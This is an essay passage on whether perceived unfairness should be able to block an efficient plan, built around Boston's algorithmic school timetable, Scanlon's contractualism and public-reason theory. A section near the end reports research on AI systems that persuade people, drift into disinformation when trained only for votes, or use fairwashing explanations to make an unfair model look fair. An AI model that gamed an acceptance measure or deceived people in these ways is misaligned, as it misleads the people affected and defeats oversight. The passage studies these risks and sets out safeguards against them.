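| Veil of ignorance | How people choose the AI's principle | A choice made without knowing their position |
| Fair public process | How a society agrees on principles for AI | Arguments and agreement |

Equal decision shares would work badly for a plan like Boston's school timetable. Each family prefers the timetable that gives its own children's schools the best hours, so the AI would in effect pick one family at random and set the whole city's school hours to suit it. The flatmates can expect their turn on another Friday, but a city cannot change its school hours every week. Checking the inputs would not have helped much either, because the parents complained about the new hours, not the data behind them.

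The veil of ignorance fits a citywide plan better, and Boston accidentally came close to using one when its school board approved the policy before families knew their own schools' hours. But the families didn't choose the policy's aims, and nobody asked them to choose between a larger total benefit and a limit on how much any one school could lose.

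## Should a perception of unfairness be able to stop an efficient plan?

A limit on how much any one school could lose would let a few hundred families stop a plan that helps thousands. Whether they should have that power depends on whether their complaint is an obstacle to overcome, evidence that the planner has miscounted, or a claim that nobody may impose the plan on them.

A complaint about new school hours in Boston shows how these views differ. QUEST, a parents' group, quoted an article by Johannah Haney, a parent of children in the city's schools, who argued that the new hours would most harm low-income families, single parents and working women. After-school care for two children from 3.25 to 6.00 p.m. cost more than $700 a month at one YMCA, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. An earlier finish would raise that cost.

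### Complaints as an obstacle

On the practical view, a planner needs to deal with complaints only because they can stop a good plan. Roth's work on repugnance comes close to this view, since he treats distaste as a limit on design whether or not the distaste is justified. A planner who took the practical view could respond to Haney by subsidising after-school care, trying the new hours for a year, or explaining what the bus savings would pay for.

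Stockholm's congestion charge is the best example in support of this approach. Most residents opposed the charge before it began and supported it a year or two later, so a veto in 2005 would have blocked a policy they came to want.

But the practical view gives the planner no reason to care why people stop objecting. Under this view, a subsidy that covers a family's childcare is no better than a leaflet that distracts them from the cost, if both win the same number of votes. It also lets the planner ignore people who cannot resist, however much they stand to lose.

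### Complaints as evidence

On the evidence view, a complaint may reveal a loss that the designer's measure left out. None of the aims Boston gave its algorithm covered the cost of childcare. In Haney's figures, $700 a month paid for 155 minutes of care a day. At that rate, a school day that ended 90 minutes earlier would add roughly $400 a month, or $4,000 over a ten-month school year. If 3,000 families faced that increase, their extra bills would cancel out the $12 million a year the district expected to save. Other families would have saved money because their schools would finish later, so the district needed to estimate the net change in childcare costs.

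A complaint can also rest on a false belief. QUEST took the district's racial analysis to show that every major group would have fewer starts between 8.00 and 9.00, but according to Ellen Goodman's account of the district's analysis, every group would have more. Unless they counted different things, one of them was wrong, and parents who relied on the wrong account misjudged the plan.

Complaints are also a biased sample of losses, because people protest a change more readily than an arrangement they are used to. Scharfenberg's Boston Globe article *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer* reported that schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely to have the start times parents prized most. A planner who only counted protests would give too much weight to what these families might lose and too little to what others were already losing.

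Still, not all the opponents were defending an old advantage. The civil-rights groups had no reason to protect wealthier families' start times, yet they called the decision "not racially equitable" and expected it to harm families of colour.

Better data would not settle every complaint. QUEST also asked whether spreading hardship equally is enough to make a plan good, which depends on what the district owes its families.

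### Complaints as a challenge to legitimacy

On the legitimacy view, a large total benefit is not enough to justify imposing a plan on people who could reasonably reject it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, someone who objects to a burden under this test has to compare it with the burdens that the alternatives would put on other people. The objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

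Suppose a district has three possible timetables, and can score how heavily each one burdens the family it affects worst.

| Timetable | Total benefit | Heaviest burden on one family |
|--|--|--|
| Existing | 0 | 6 (a teenager starts very early) |
| Proposed | 500 | 9 (a poor family needs more childcare) |
| Compromise | 400 | 5 (a family has to change its routine) |

The poor family can reasonably reject the proposed timetable, because it would burden them more heavily than the compromise would burden anyone. But they can't insist on keeping the existing timetable, because the teenager can reasonably reject that one. The status quo has to pass the same test as any other plan, so the test does not automatically favour families who are already doing well. Scanlon applies it to general principles, such as a rule that no school may move by more than an hour, not to individual timetables.

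People can also reject a principle because of how it treats them. Suppose a lawn will survive if 90% of people keep off it, and a rule lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it. Others can reasonably object, even if the alternative is that nobody walks on it, because the rule favours some people because of their race.

A ballot can measure whether people reject a plan, but not whether their rejection is reasonable. Parents who vote down a timetable only to protect an unfair advantage reject it unreasonably. Conversely, the tenant in Kahneman and colleagues' survey might pay the landlord's opportunistic rent increase despite having good grounds to reject it.

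Political philosophers have a similar idea, public reason, which requires that rules be justifiable to everyone they bind. They disagree about how much to idealise those people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*. Rawls considers what reasonable people could accept, meaning people who are willing to propose and keep fair terms and who recognise that others can disagree in good faith. Gerald Gaus stays closer to real people and asks what they would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own values. Habermas relies more on actual discussion, provided it is open to everyone and free of coercion.

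They also disagree about which decisions need this kind of justification. Rawls applies public reason to constitutional questions and basic justice, so a school timetable would probably fall outside it. Charles Larmore extends it to coercion in general, which would include a timetable that families have to follow.

The legitimacy view has a serious problem because somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable, and an official who wants the plan to go ahead has an interest in finding that none are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* traces how earlier social-contract theorists replaced actual consent with hypothetical consent, partly to justify uses of power that people opposed. Kugelberg's *Democratising Public Reason* (2021) argues that public-reason theories pay too little attention to democratic values. But a theory that counts every actual objection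 would let a racist veto a law against discrimination.

Comparing burdens one by one can also block very good plans. If a plan gives 1,000 households a gain of 5 each and one household a loss of 30, the net gain is 4,970. But that one household can reject the plan because its loss is larger than any other household's gain. The others could compensate it by giving up only 0.03 each, but money can't easily make up for some losses, such as a young child's lost sleep.

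### Whose perceptions count?

People who would never use a service often outnumber those who depend on it. In 2025, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan compared the two groups' views of AI that decides who gets welfare benefits (*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*). Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (an AI that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims). Some answered for themselves, and others as they thought the other group would.

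| | United States | Britain |
|--|--|--|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted for each week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' preference for AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guess about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guess about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

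The British participants earned a bonus for accurate guesses, so the non-claimants' errors were probably not due to lack of effort. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not noticeably improve their guesses. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a human had no significant effect on their preferences.

An opinion poll would largely hide the claimants' view. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, so their ratings lowered the overall average by only about 1.2 points (0.2 × 5.9). A system set to suit that average would be almost five points away from what claimants wanted.

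The gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and nobody's benefits were at stake. But the two groups also differed in a third experiment, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. They also gave slightly less weight to wrongful rejections, so a greater fear of errors does not explain the difference. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. On the evidence view, this is a good reason to ask claimants directly.

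The people affected by a plan will not always agree on whether it is fair. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms that advise on job interviews or bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally, others about an "affirmative" algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups, and others about one that favoured historically privileged groups. A comparison group did not learn how the algorithm treated different groups.

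Equal treatment was the most popular option in both settings. For job interviews, people rated the affirmative algorithm above the one that favoured privileged groups, and more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more. For bail, people rated these two algorithms about equally badly on average, but non-white participants thought the affirmative algorithm was fairer than white participants did.

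These divisions were much smaller than the agreement. By a standard measure of effect size, the type of algorithm accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail. Differences in how political groups (for hiring) or racial groups (for bail) rated the algorithms accounted for about 2%.

Lima and colleagues think people disagreed partly because they had different ideas of who is marginalised. When asked, 81.6% named racial minorities but only 15.6% named people on low incomes. Explaining past discrimination to participants did not significantly change their ratings. A timetable that deliberately gave the best hours to neighbourhoods that used to have the worst might divide a city in the same way, and explaining the history might not help.

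### An AI that changes minds instead of the plan

Acceptance depends on how somebody presents a plan as well as on the plan itself. The constraint is therefore really

*a*(*x*, *m*) ≥ *t*

where *m* is the message that people receive about plan *x*. An AI rewarded for perceived fairness can look for a fairer plan or a more persuasive message, and a new message needs no extra buses. In the example of 100 households, plan A had the largest total but only 40% acceptance. A chatbot that won over 11 more households would get it through a majority vote unchanged. This is a good result if the households learned something true and a bad one if the chatbot misled them, but the acceptance figure is 51% in both cases.

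Human publicists can mislead people too, but AI can hold a separate conversation with every resident and learn from the results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. In one method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 percentage points. The Habermas Machine also chooses among drafts by predicting people's reactions, but it predicts how they will rank a statement, not how much the statement will change their minds.

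The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Only 36–42% of the persuasive effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o, so support that a chatbot creates before a vote could shrink considerably by the time a plan starts.

AI can also change what people do without making them like a plan more. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that short conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that produced the most signatures were not the ones that most increased support for the petition. An AI rewarded for signatures might therefore mobilise people who already agree and do nothing to answer those who object. However, the participants were paid to take part,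 and signing a petition takes little effort.

An AI can learn to deceive people without being told to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write campaign messages that won votes from simulated voters. After training, one of them, a version of Llama, won about 55% of votes against its untrained version. The share of its messages that contained disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, although it was instructed to be truthful. The increase is small in absolute terms, but it came from training that rewarded only votes, much like the training of Democratic AI.

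These experiments were about politics, and none tested whether a chatbot can make an unfair plan seem fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated a more direct way to do that. Its program searches for a short list of rules that closely matches an unfair model's decisions but scores better on a measure of fairness. The model's owner can then publish these rules as an explanation, and people will judge rules that the model does not use.

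False explanations can be very convincing. The 2024 study *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* based the main result stated in its title on 1,192 people's ratings of news headlines.

Even an honest explanation can distract people from the plan. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of people deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a nursing rota. When the AI explained its advice, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the rota, but they were not significantly more likely to accept the advice.

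But explanations can also expose unfairness if that is their purpose. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made parole decisions with help from an AI. Explanations designed to reveal the AI's bias made the decisions fairer on several measures, with little effect on overall accuracy.

### Safeguards against manipulation

A short warning can weaken an AI's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half. One of the two experiments concerned housing policy, including whether to allow denser housing in participants' own neighbourhoods, which is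 close to what a city might propose. A warning might also make people discount accurate information, but Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested that.

Another safeguard is to compare an AI's influence with that of a fair discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) does this with deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public learns about and discusses an issue before answering questions. If talking to a chatbot changes people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, that is some evidence that the chatbot informed them. The comparison needs an earlier poll on the same issue, and there would not be one for a new school timetable.

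Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a fair system should pass both a formal audit and an assessment by the people subject to its decisions. Requiring both would make manipulation harder, because a persuasive message cannot change the audit's result. A designer could also take the message out of the AI's control by having an independent body describe every plan in the same format, including each family's losses. The AI would then be rewarded based only on reactions to those descriptions. This would come closer to Scanlon's "informed, unforced" agreement than a vote held after the AI has promoted its plan.

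### The cost of ignoring complaints

If planners disregard perceptions of unfairness because they may be false or manipulated, nobody outside the planning office can correct its mistakes. Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme, demanded repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. Dong and colleagues quote a report from 2019–20 in which the government celebrated processing 1.3 million claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years. The report put complaints about long waits and rejected claims into one category, so its total could not show whether people wanted faster decisions or more accurate ones.

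A planner can take a complaint seriously without giving it a veto. Suppose a plan will do 100 units of good a year if a complaint is mistaken and 100 units of harm a year if it is right, and a three-month review would find out which. If the complaint is mistaken, the review delays the plan and costs 25. If it is right, the review prevents a year of harm that would otherwise occur before anyone stopped the plan. With *p* as the probability that the complaint is right, the review is worthwhile if

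100*p* > 25(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.2

If the plan would take four years to undo, the review prevents 400 units of harm, so *p* needs to be only about 0.06. A complaint that is probably mistaken can therefore justify a delay, especially when a plan is hard to reverse.

Permanently stopping a plan requires a stronger reason than a perception that it is unfair. The review might provide one by finding that the losses outweigh the benefits, or that a workable alternative would avoid a burden. If it finds neither, the planner may still have to give way to protesters who have the power to block the plan, but the people who would have benefited then have their own complaint.
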